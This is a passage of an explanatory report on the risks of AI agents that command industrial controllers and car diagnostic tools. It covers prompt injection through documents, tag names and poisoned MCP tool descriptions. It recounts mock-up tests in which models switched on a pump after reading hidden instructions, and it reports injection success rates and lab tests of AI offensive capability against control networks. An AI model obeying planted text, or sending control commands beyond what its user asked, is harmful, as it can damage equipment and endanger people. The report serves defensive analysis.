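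These tests show what a dongle will put on the bus but not how a real car would react, since the simulator has no gateway, brakes or steering. Gesteira-Miñarro and colleagues suggest that makers add connection timeouts and a list of allowed frames, but acknowledge that a list for every car model would need more storage and a secure way to update it. They advise drivers to unplug the dongle when it isn't in use.

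### Industrial controllers that act on any well-formed request

A basic Modbus request contains a device number, a function such as "read" or "write", a register number and, for a write, the new value. It has no field for a password or a signature. The device checks only that it supports the function, that the register exists and perhaps that the value is in range, and then carries out the request.

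Siemens' older S7comm protocol works in much the same way. A program that connects to the PLC can read or overwrite its memory unless an engineer has set a password or a protection level. The newer S7-1500 and recent versions of the S7-1200 reject simple reads and writes from other devices, which Siemens calls GET and PUT, until an engineer allows them. An engineer may well allow them to connect an operator panel or another company's software, and the permission then remains in place for any device that connects later.

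Unlike a CAN frame, a request over Ethernet carries the sender's network address, and a firewall can filter by it. But the address identifies a computer at best. An attacker who controls an approved engineering workstation sends from an approved address, and so does a misdirected agent whose tool server runs there.

In a plant, an injected write competes with the PLC's own program, which runs repeatedly, often many times a second, and writes freshly calculated values to memory on each pass. If an outside program overwrites one of these values, the PLC may replace it within milliseconds. But the control program normally only reads setpoints, so a setpoint forged with a single request stays until somebody corrects it. Class 1 writes, the shallowest kind, are therefore often the easiest to make last.

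The most reliable limit is to keep requests from reaching the PLC at all. Network segmentation puts barriers between a plant's levels that let only specified connections through. A unidirectional gateway is stricter, because its hardware carries data out of the control network and nothing back in. An agent that reads a copy of the historian outside such a gateway has no way to write to the control network through it. The agent also can't send useful commands, and the protection is lost if the owner later opens a second connection for convenience.

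### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

Attackers are using this openness now. On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency announced a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (NSA, 2026). The advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), covers controllers from the old S7-200 to the current S7-1500, including the S7-1500's safety versions.

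The agencies report that attackers are currently using internet scanning services to find controllers that are exposed or poorly segmented, and are getting into devices with default or minimal authentication. The reported attacks use Python scripts built on Snap7, an open-source library for S7comm, and the agencies describe the scripts as AI-generated. The attackers disguise the scripts as monitoring software and use them to read and write data blocks, the areas of memory where a PLC program keeps values such as setpoints. The scripts can also reach configuration data and the control program.

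The agencies present the attackers' purpose as an inference. They assess that the activity is "likely" reconnaissance, meant to develop capabilities and prepare for later disruption. They say the reads and writes are "potentially" for reconnaissance, testing or getting into position. The advisory lists writes among attackers' current activities, but elsewhere treats disruptive writes as a future threat. Both can be true if the writes so far were tests, though the agencies don't state this.

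They also don't disclose how they know that a model produced the scripts, what values the attackers wrote or how many sites were involved. They name no attacker and report no physical damage. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, without confirmed destructive attacks.

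Infosecurity Magazine calls the August scripts "likely linked" to reports of suspected Iranian attacks on water systems in several US states. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), US agencies reported in April that Iran-affiliated attackers had targeted Rockwell Automation controllers, in some cases altering project files and the data on operators' screens. A later update added Siemens and Schneider Electric equipment. The August advisory doesn't link the scripts to these attacks.

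AI's contribution is also hard to measure from the outside. The agencies write that it dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to build such tools, but they publish no comparison. Snap7 already handles the protocol details, so a competent programmer could write a basic read-and-write script without AI. A model probably helps more with adapting scripts to many controller types, and it helps people who couldn't have written the basic script themselves. The agencies describe AI as an aid to writing scripts and don't report an agent that chose its own commands. Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson was to stop giving attackers a path to the critical system.

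At plants that run their own agents, a legitimate tool server built on Snap7 would produce much the same traffic as these scripts. The agencies advise owners to look for Python programs that use S7comm outside approved workstations, writes outside maintenance windows, and timing that suggests a script instead of a person. A legitimate agent could match all three signs. Its owner would need to record where the tool server runs and which writes it may make, or staff will get used to dismissing the alarms that a real intrusion would set off.

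## How compromised tools and untrusted data redirect an agent

An attacker who can't reach a PLC may still be able to influence the agent that commands it. A plant's agent reads documents, web pages and replies from tool servers, and outsiders write some of that material. If any of it leads the agent to set a pump to the wrong speed, the PLC receives an ordinary command from an approved address.

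An attacker can cause the same wrong speed in three ways. Hostile text can make the model output a command for that speed. A compromised tool server or adapter can send the command regardless of the model's output. Or a compromised tool can report a false measurement, so that an agent working as intended commands a speed that would be right if the measurement were true. A defence against one of these often does not stop the other two.

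### Three ways to overfill a tank

Suppose pump 2 fills a 200-cubic-metre water tank that is 90 per cent full, leaving room for 20 cubic metres. At full speed the pump delivers 120 cubic metres an hour and consumers draw 40, so the tank gains 80 an hour and overflows after 15 minutes. The agent can read the level and set the pump's speed, and it normally slows the pump as the tank fills.

An attacker may need only a document to redirect the model. For example, an operator asks the agent to summarise a contractor's report that contains a hidden instruction to run pump 2 at 100 per cent. The model makes that tool call, and the server carries it out correctly. The agent's log, the network traffic and the level reading are all accurate, so the problem is visible only when the call is compared with the operator's request. A rule in the tool server could stop the call, such as one that refuses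 full speed when the tank is more than 80 per cent full.

That rule is useless if the attacker controls the tool server, because the attacker can remove it. The agent now reads 90 per cent and asks for a speed of 20 per cent, but the server sends 100 per cent to the PLC and reports that it set 20. The server could also send the command when the agent isn't running. A better model wouldn't prevent this, and neither would an operator who approves each call, because the operator would see only the request for 20 per cent. Checks therefore have to run outside the server, such as in the PLC's own program or in a monitor that compares the agent's calls with the commands on the network. In a car, a hijacked adapter could alter or send commands in the same way.

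An attacker who can falsify a reading doesn't need a write tool. If the level tool falsely returns 30 per cent, the agent calculates that the tank has room for 140 cubic metres, enough for an hour and three quarters of pumping at full speed, and sets the pump to 100 per cent. An operator looking at the same reading would probably approve the command, and the 80 per cent rule would allow it if it relies on that reading. A second level sensor that reports by another route would expose the error, and a float switch that cuts the pump's power would prevent the overflow whatever the agent and the server did.

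One compromised MCP server controls the tool descriptions an agent reads, the commands it sends and the readings it gets back. Such a server is easy to install by accident. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 per cent had users run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. Attackers also publish packages whose names differ from a popular server's by a letter or so. Signing tool software would help users detect altered copies, but it would not protect them from a server whose developer is the attacker.

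### Where hostile text enters

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes prompt injection to models' inability to reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if the agent reads it in other content. Either can change which tool the model picks, the values it supplies or how it interprets earlier results. A changed value is probably the hardest to notice, because an operator who asked for a new pump speed expects a call to the pump tool and may not check the number.

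| Entry point | Who can usually write there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, emails, web pages | Anyone who can send or publish one | When a task calls for it |
| Tag names and alarm texts | Engineers, contractors, anyone else with access to the SCADA project | Whenever it lists tags or alarms |
| Fault-code descriptions | Whoever maintains the lookup table or web page | After a diagnostic scan |
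| Tool descriptions | The tool server's developer | Typically from the start of a session |
| Updates to a trusted tool | The same developer, or someone who has taken over the account | After the update |
| Replies from other servers in the session | Those servers' operators, and the authors of whatever they fetch | After any call to them |

In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet published a log of an agent listing the tags in a simulated plant. Each tag's name, type and value entered the model's context as text, after the user's question, so a tag name could carry an instruction even though engineers think of it as an identifier. Alarm texts are often full sentences already, and someone allowed to edit them but not to operate a pump could leave an instruction there for an agent that can operate it. veganmosfet didn't test this route, so it's unclear how often it would work.

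A basic OBD-II fault code is two bytes long, too short to contain a sentence. Its explanation comes from a table in the tool server or, for an obscure manufacturer's code, perhaps from a web search. After scanning a car, an agent may therefore read an anonymous forum post while it still has a tool for clearing the codes.

In 2022, researchers at the industrial security company Claroty used a programmable logic controller (PLC) to attack the software that reads it, a technique they called the Evil PLC attack. They placed crafted data on the PLC, and when an engineer connected to it and retrieved its program, flaws in the engineering software let them take over the workstation. Manufacturers could fix those flaws one by one. When a language model follows an instruction in an alarm text, there is no comparable line of code to correct, because the model is processing the instruction as it processes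 all text.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description or output so that the agent misuses that tool or another one. Descriptions are a particularly good place to hide them because, according to *MCP-ITP* (2026), the agent's program typically loads descriptions into the system prompt, alongside the developers' standing instructions. The hostile text is then present before the operator asks anything.

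A poisoned tool can redirect an agent that never calls it. In the variant that *MCP-ITP* studies, the tool's description alone leads the agent to misuse a more powerful tool that is already installed. In a plant, the description of a weather tool with no connection to the control network could lead the agent to call the pump tool.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured a related attack, in which a poisoned tool description makes the agent finish the user's task and then send a record of the exchange to the attacker's tool. The study tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with five tool servers. In the 18 combinations of model and server where the tools worked properly, the agent called the attacker's tool in 62.64 to 100 per cent of runs. In 16 of those combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user judging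 the agent by its results would have had little reason for suspicion.

This attack could work only if somebody enabled the attacker's server alongside the useful one, the agent's program showed that server's description to the model, and the permission rules allowed the extra call. An owner can prevent the first condition by giving an agent with write access only the servers it needs, and the third by requiring separate authorisation for each write. Filtering the descriptions is less promising, because one detector that Hu and colleagues tried also flagged 85.53 per cent of the harmless ones.

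A review at installation can also fail because the server can change a tool's description later. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) lists this "rug pull" among the known forms of tool poisoning, along with tool shadowing, in which one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. An agent program could store a fingerprint of each approved description and refuse changed ones until somebody has read them. This would still miss changes to a tool's code that leave its description the same.

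*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) is the largest recent measurement of tool poisoning, covering 12 frameworks for building agents, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Overall, 22.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, and an audit of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the frameworks. In about 65 per cent of the successes, the agent called the attacker's tool, but there was no confirmed contact with the attacker's computer or theft of a secret. Such calls are weaker evidence of harm when the concern is data theft, but on a control network, a call that sends a write command may already have started a pump.

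Switching frameworks probably won't help much. *Weighing the Envelope* cites a measurement in which results differed significantly between models but not between frameworks. It also cites MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers, on which more capable models were often easier to exploit. This may be because they follow instructions more reliably, including the attacker's.

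Newer models appear to resist some of these attacks better. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a version of the protocol for web pages. The average success rate was lower for the newer models in three of five attacks that relied on how a tool was described, in one case falling from 35 to 17 per cent, and was unchanged in the other two. Two attacks that exploited the way tools are registered still succeeded 94 and 100 per cent of the time. Distrusting suspicious descriptions doesn't help a model when a hostile tool looks exactly like the one it needs.

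### The SCADA mock-up tests of 2025

veganmosfet has tried persuasion on industrial tools. In July 2025, the author connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4, to the community tool server for Siemens' WinCC V8. The server controlled a simple imitation of the SCADA system instead of a plant. In the scenario, an engineer asks for a summary of a PDF that has arrived by email and looks like a salary request. The PDF also contained an instruction that a human reader couldn't see. Claude wrote a normal summary and called the write tool, which switched on the simulated pump. No confirmation prompt appeared because the user had earlier chosen "always accept", as people tend to do when a program asks too often.

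For the November 2025 tests, veganmosfet wrote a small agent that could fetch web pages and read or set values in another mock-up. The user asked for a page that contained invisible text, and all six models tested ended up switching on the pump. The models ranged from a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on the author's own computer to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The same page worked on the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed new text, and the text for GPT-5 took the most effort to write.

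Two written precautions failed. The agent's standing instructions were to prefer read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the write tool's description included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment. When the author complained afterwards, GPT-5 apologised and offered to switch the pump off again.

These demonstrations all come from one author, veganmosfet, who used mock-ups and gives no success rates. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. "Every model failed" means each switched on the pump at least once, after however many attempts it took to find a text that worked. The November agent had no permission checks, so that test shows which calls the models would produce but not how many a product with confirmation prompts would carry out.

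veganmosfet's advice doesn't depend on any success rate. It is to remove the write tools from the server and also to disable writes in the SCADA system itself. The second step still protects the plant if somebody later installs a different server, or if an attacker takes over the existing one.

### Weaknesses in the protocol itself

Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP makes these attacks easier than they need to be. They identify three weaknesses in the specification's original version:

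- A server declares its own capabilities, and nothing in the protocol lets the agent's program verify them. A server that claims only to provide data can later do more.
- A server may ask the agent's model to complete a text, a feature called sampling, and may label that text as coming from the user. None of the three agent programs that the authors examined showed users the difference.
- The protocol sets no boundaries between servers in the same session, so a reply from one can lead to a call to another.

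The study ran 847 attack scenarios against three models, once with tools connected through MCP and once with the same tools connected directly. Attacks succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time through MCP and 26.4 per cent without it. The gap was widest for attacks that crossed from one server to another, which succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time through MCP and 19.7 per cent without it.

With one compromised server, the attack success rate rose from 47.8 per cent when it was the only server to 78.3 per cent when it was one of five. A maintenance agent could easily use five servers, for email, manuals, work orders, weather and SCADA. Instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation cut the cross-server rate only from 61.3 to 47.2 per cent.

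The proposed extension, AttestMCP, requires a server to hold a signed certificate for its capabilities and adds a message authentication code to every message. It also labels text that comes from a server and requires the user to authorise data flows between servers. In the paper's tests, it lowered the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the program had stored the certificate. Users would not notice this delay, because the model itself typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds.

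The more important drawback of isolating servers is that agents complete fewer tasks. Agents completed 94.2 per cent of their tasks without isolation, 87.4 per cent when the user had to approve each crossing between servers, and 61.8 per cent when the program blocked all crossings. Cross-server attacks succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time with user approval and 8.7 per cent with a complete block. AttestMCP uses approval by default, but its evaluation reports the same 8.7 per cent cross-server figure as the complete block. If the evaluation used the stricter mode, an owner who keeps the default should expect less protection than the headline figure suggests.

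The paper also acknowledges that it didn't test attackers trying to get around AttestMCP and that it assumed users read every authorisation prompt carefully. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all old by 2026 standards, so the comparison between conditions is more useful than the rates themselves.

In the pump example, AttestMCP mainly helps against manipulative messages from another server. An attacker who takes over a certified server can still use it to send commands or report a false level, and those messages will carry valid codes. The codes also cover only the connection between the agent's program and the tool server, not the connection between the tool server and the controller.

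### Injection rates for late-2026 models

Developers and independent testers now publish how often injected instructions succeed against current models. A common measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario works. These figures cover only attacks that manipulate the model, so they don't measure the risk from a server that sends its own commands regardless of what the model does.

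The security company Gray Swan publicly records such tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for Google's and Nvidia's models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

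| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scores 20.0 per cent in the comparison that Schneier on Security quotes and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's document, although both tests come from Gray Swan. The sets of attacks or the model's settings presumably differed. A difference of half a percentage point between two models therefore means little, though the gap between 2 and 94 per cent is real.

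A plant operator that wants to keep its data on site may prefer to run an open-weight model on its own computers, but iAfrica reports that such models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation. A model chosen to keep the control network isolated could therefore be easier to redirect with a hostile document.

Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, 57.1 per cent had succeeded by that point. The tests behind OpenAI's 8.5 per cent cover coding, tool use and computer use, with goals such as data theft and unauthorised payments. It may be easier or harder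 to make an agent start a pump, and a plant owner would have to test that separately.

An agent with no failures in a test can still be vulnerable. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from The Decoder, reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios the model might meet, it could still be vulnerable in up to about 2.3 per cent of them (3/129, at 95 per cent confidence). But attackers don't choose scenarios at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that scored 0.00 per cent in a commissioned test. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, on a small sample.

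The number of attacks in a test is less informative than it seems. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on researchers who retrained a small model on attacks that two automated tools had found. The version trained on 7,132 attacks later succumbed to attack in up to 47.5 per cent of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks.

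### From single attempts to months of operation

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Published figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how well this works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. The formula predicts:

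1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38 per cent

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

The estimate is fairly close for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for 100, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries. Repeated attempts still help the attacker, since the measured success rate at 100 attempts is 13 times the rate at one.

The average number of successes is easier to estimate because the attempts don't have to be independent. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, so about 0.21 per cent got through. A thousand such attempts would produce about two successes on average.

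An attempt here means a hostile text that reaches the model. A call that returns a genuine tank level from a sound server doesn't count, so the number of tool calls alone is a poor measure of risk. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 texts a day and one in 100,000 is hostile. It meets a hostile text every ten days on average, and if 0.21 per cent of attempts succeed, one succeeds about every 13 years. If an attacker targets the plant and gets ten hostile emails a day to the agent, the average time between successes falls to about 48 days.

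A poisoned tool description is worse, because it is in the context for every task. At 200 tasks a day, the same rate gives one successful attack about every two and a half days. But the rate doesn't strictly apply here, because the model would process one text repeatedly rather than 200 different ones. Most texts would fail every time, and a few would work on most tasks.

If a fleet of 1,000 cars runs the same agent and every car reads the same hostile page, the page might affect none of them or several hundred, rather than the two or so that an average of 0.21 per cent suggests. This is because the same model, tools and text tend to give the same result.

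## What agents have done on control equipment: mistakes and measured ability

An agent can damage equipment without an attacker being involved, because a PLC carries out mistaken commands as well as hostile ones. People and ordinary scripts make most of the same mistakes, but an agent can repeat one faster than a person would. It also usually works from a few lines of text, so it doesn't hear a motor straining or see water on the floor.

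### Ordinary mistakes and their physical effects

Suppose a building keeps its hot-water tank at 60 °C, which is 140 °F. An agent that writes 140 to a controller working in Celsius requests water above boiling point, and the controller will probably reject the value as out of range. The opposite mix-up is harder to catch. If the agent writes 60 to a controller working in Fahrenheit, the target becomes about 16 °C and the heater stays off. Nothing breaks, but the water slowly cools into the range of roughly 20 to 45 °C, in which *Legionella* bacteria grow.

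An agent can also send the right value to the wrong device. Many plants have several identical pumps, distinguished only by number. If the agent starts pump 3 instead of pump 2, the command is valid and the speed is reasonable, but pump 3's outlet valve may be closed, which would make the pump overheat. The reply won't reveal the error, because it correctly shows that pump 3 is running. To detect the error, the agent would have to check the flow in the pipe that pump 2 feeds.

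Old readings cause trouble when a process changes quickly. The tank in the earlier example holds 200 cubic metres and gains 80 an hour with its pump at full speed. An agent that reads a level of 80 per cent calculates that the tank has 40 cubic metres of room and will take 30 minutes to fill. If the tool server took that reading from a cache and it is 20 minutes old, the tank has since gained about 27 cubic metres, so it is now 93 per cent full and will overflow in 10 minutes. If the agent plans to check again in 25 minutes, the tank will have been overflowing for 15 minutes by then.

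Whether a retry does harm depends on how the developer designed the command. An agent can safely repeat "set pump 2 to 60 per cent", because the second call changes nothing, but each repeat of "add 5 litres of disinfectant" adds another dose. If the dosing pump carries out three calls in a row but the replies are lost, the water has received 15 litres, and the agent has three timeouts and no record of a successful dose. Repeated starts can also damage a large electric motor, which draws several times its normal current while it speeds up and then needs time to cool.

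The hardest mistakes to spot are commands that would be correct at another moment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the workpiece. Both commands are correct and in the right order, but the program doesn't check that the gripper is holding anything before it raises the lift.

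Cars pose similar hazards. Many diesel cars have a workshop routine that burns the soot out of the exhaust filter, which makes the exhaust extremely hot. The engine ECU can block the routine from starting while the car is moving, but neither the ECU nor an agent that has only the fault code can determine whether the car is in a ventilated workshop or on dry grass.

Many wrong writes have no effect. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on real PLCs connected to a simulated process, notes that a valid write may be irrelevant to the process or too weak to sustain a change, or the control program may overwrite it. This limits the harm from mistakes, but it also means that an agent can't treat an accepted write as proof that the process changed.

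### An agent that disabled a PLC

At least one agent has permanently disabled a physical programmable logic controller while doing what its users asked. It wrote to the wrong memory during an authorised security exercise, which the device-security company Forescout described in September 2026. Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller.

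One ruined device is weak evidence for a ranking of risks. The work was also far more delicate than changing setpoints, so the case is a poor guide to how often a plant's agent would do such damage. It does show that an obedient agent can still ruin equipment, because neither hostile text nor disobedience caused the damage.

### How often models get control programs right

Error rates have been measured mainly for writing PLC programs, which is what most of the automation vendors' agents do. Kim and colleagues drew on 2,201 project files and engineering documents to design 100 synthetic tasks, some about positioning machinery and others about moving workpieces. For each task, the model received a description of the devices, their signals and their response times, and wrote a complete program. A simulator then ran the program, moved the virtual machinery and fed the sensor values back.

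The simulator repeated each task under different conditions, such as a slower device, giving 473 cases in total. Six models wrote three programs per task, each in a single attempt without tools or feedback. The tasks are solvable, since the researchers' reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule.

GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and 84 per cent of the medium cases, in which several functions of one job depend on each other. It completed 25 per cent of the hard cases, in which independent jobs share equipment, such as two orders that need the same shuttle. The other models' success rates followed much the same pattern.

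| Model | Hard positioning tasks: success | Safety violations | Hard handling tasks: success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8% | 63.0% | 22.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 75.0% | 17.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 57.1% |

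A safety violation here means that the program broke a stated rule, for example by moving a device when conditions should have blocked the movement. The researchers count violations separately from success because a program can finish its job and still break a rule on the way. On the hard handling tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about five times as many cases as Claude Sonnet 5, but the two had almost the same rate of violations.

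Many of the bad programs had passed the researchers' initial check, which tested whether each program had the right format and used the right inputs and outputs. Among the cases whose programs passed, 37 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 31 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's still ended in a failed task or a violation. But more of Gemini's programs failed the initial check, so GPT-5.5 did better overall. It completed the task without a violation in about 62 per cent of all cases, compared with about 57 per cent for Gemini.

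Kim and colleagues adapted four more elaborate workflows in which the model, GPT-5.5, also checks and revises its program. Each improved results on some groups of tasks and worsened them on others. In one failure, a program that had to hand a workpiece to a receiving device waited for the device to confirm receipt before releasing the workpiece. The device could confirm only after the release, so the machine stood still. The program had passed the workflow's checks because the workflow also generated the properties to check, and these contained the same misunderstanding. An independent test, or a reviewer who knows the machine, would have been more likely to find the error.

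These figures describe first drafts in a simulator, and Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulator's plant responses with measurements from physical equipment. The comparison did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a competent engineer would test a draft before loading it. The results also don't transfer directly to live commands. Setting one pump's speed is much easier than programming a shared shuttle, but a live command takes effect before anyone can test it in a simulator.

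### Other legitimate work on plants and cars

According to the *Frontier Red Team* at Anthropic, which sells Claude, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US gave Claude a set of prepared tools and had it reconstruct attacks on a physical model of a water-treatment plant so that defenders could study them. PNNL estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The estimate measures only speed, and an agent that works fast on a test plant could still make mistakes that would be unacceptable at a real one.

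The evidence on cars is thinner. In *LLM-Powered Fuzz Testing of Automotive Diagnostic Protocols*, McShane, Celik and colleagues (2025) used only prompts to an AI model to develop a fuzzer, a program that sends a device large numbers of varied inputs to expose faults. Their fuzzer tests ECUs over UDS, and they compared it with a commercial one. This work is useful on a carmaker's test bench, where crashing an ECU reveals a fault, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would misdiagnose a customer's car or run the wrong routine on it. Pátek's investigation of his folding roof is closer to everyday diagnosis, but it is a single, unconfirmed case.

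### The UK institute's industrial range

Security tests give better evidence of whether agents can find their way around industrial systems they have never seen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated industrial network, called Cooling Tower, where an agent has to complete a seven-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run completed more than three.

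In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but earlier attempts had never got past step three, so the improvement is still clear. AISI describes its ranges at that time as small, undefended networks in which the agent starts with access, so the result doesn't show that the model could get into a defended plant.

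Newer models would probably do better than the May figure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December test on a simulated company network with much stronger protection. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

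That network had no industrial equipment, but many plants connect to an office network like it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated endpoint protection but no security staff to respond. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In a study published on 6 October 2026, the US contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitates a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the laboratory has hundreds of devices, including controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the models the boundaries of the networks they could use, but no engineering documents or source code. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί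 για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that Booz Allen used two leading models and declined to name them.

The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. In one run, they went from a breached perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, as *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports. In another scenario, an agent found the robotic arm, worked out its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it within minutes.

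The models had to stop for human approval before each exploit and each action with a physical effect, so the test did not show what they would have done unsupervised. It did show how little time an approver might have in a real emergency. Just judging a command for an unfamiliar robot arm takes a few minutes.

Even these capable models made one of the ordinary mistakes. In the SCADA scenario, a model edited the wrong version of the operators' screen, and it found the right one only after nothing changed on the displays. This kind of trial and error does little harm in a laboratory. In a working plant, the wrong version might have belonged to another production line, and the first sign of the mistake could have been a confused operator there.

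Some protections worked temporarily. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting kept a motor from starting remotely. Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models or blocked some actions, though the models often found another route.

The SCADA gateway was a weak point because it already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the models had identified. A plant's own agent with full access to such a gateway could also reach every connected device, and a mistake by the agent could affect any of them.

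Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises industrial security services and the Chantilly laboratory itself. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, the company also sells a product that lures AI attackers towards decoys, launched with an earlier report on AI attacks. This doesn't make the test wrong, but Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the environment. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* makes the same point and notes that others would need to replicate the test. The count of eight objectives met also doesn't show how often attempts succeeded, since a model could fail several times before meeting each one.

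### What the laboratories leave open

A plant needs nearly every command to be right. An agent that makes 50 writes a day and gets 99.9 per cent of them right would still make an error about every 20 days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent errs less than once in a thousand writes, a tester would need about 3,000 representative writes without an error. None of the tests above comes close to that number, and most measured attacks, where the attacker needs to succeed only once.

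Real plants also differ from test plants in ways that probably affect the mistakes agents make. A plant that has run for 20 years may have renamed pumps, sensors that read slightly high, and a valve that the night shift knows is unreliable. Little of this is in the documents an agent can read. Cars vary by model, year and previous repairs, and a test bench with a few ECUs can't reproduce situations such as a mechanic leaning into the engine bay.

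Help Net Security reports that, in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding. They also took a gas-turbine plant in the UK offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

The industrial security company Dragos reported in May that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards the control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers reported AI-written scripts but no physical damage.

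None of these studies and reports documents an agent's own command causing an accident in a working plant or a car on the road. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because they cover attacks and laboratory tests and did not survey accident records. An owner might also record such an accident as a wrong setpoint or a failed pump, and an investigator would need the tool server's log to find out that an agent had sent the command.

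## Checking a command before it is sent

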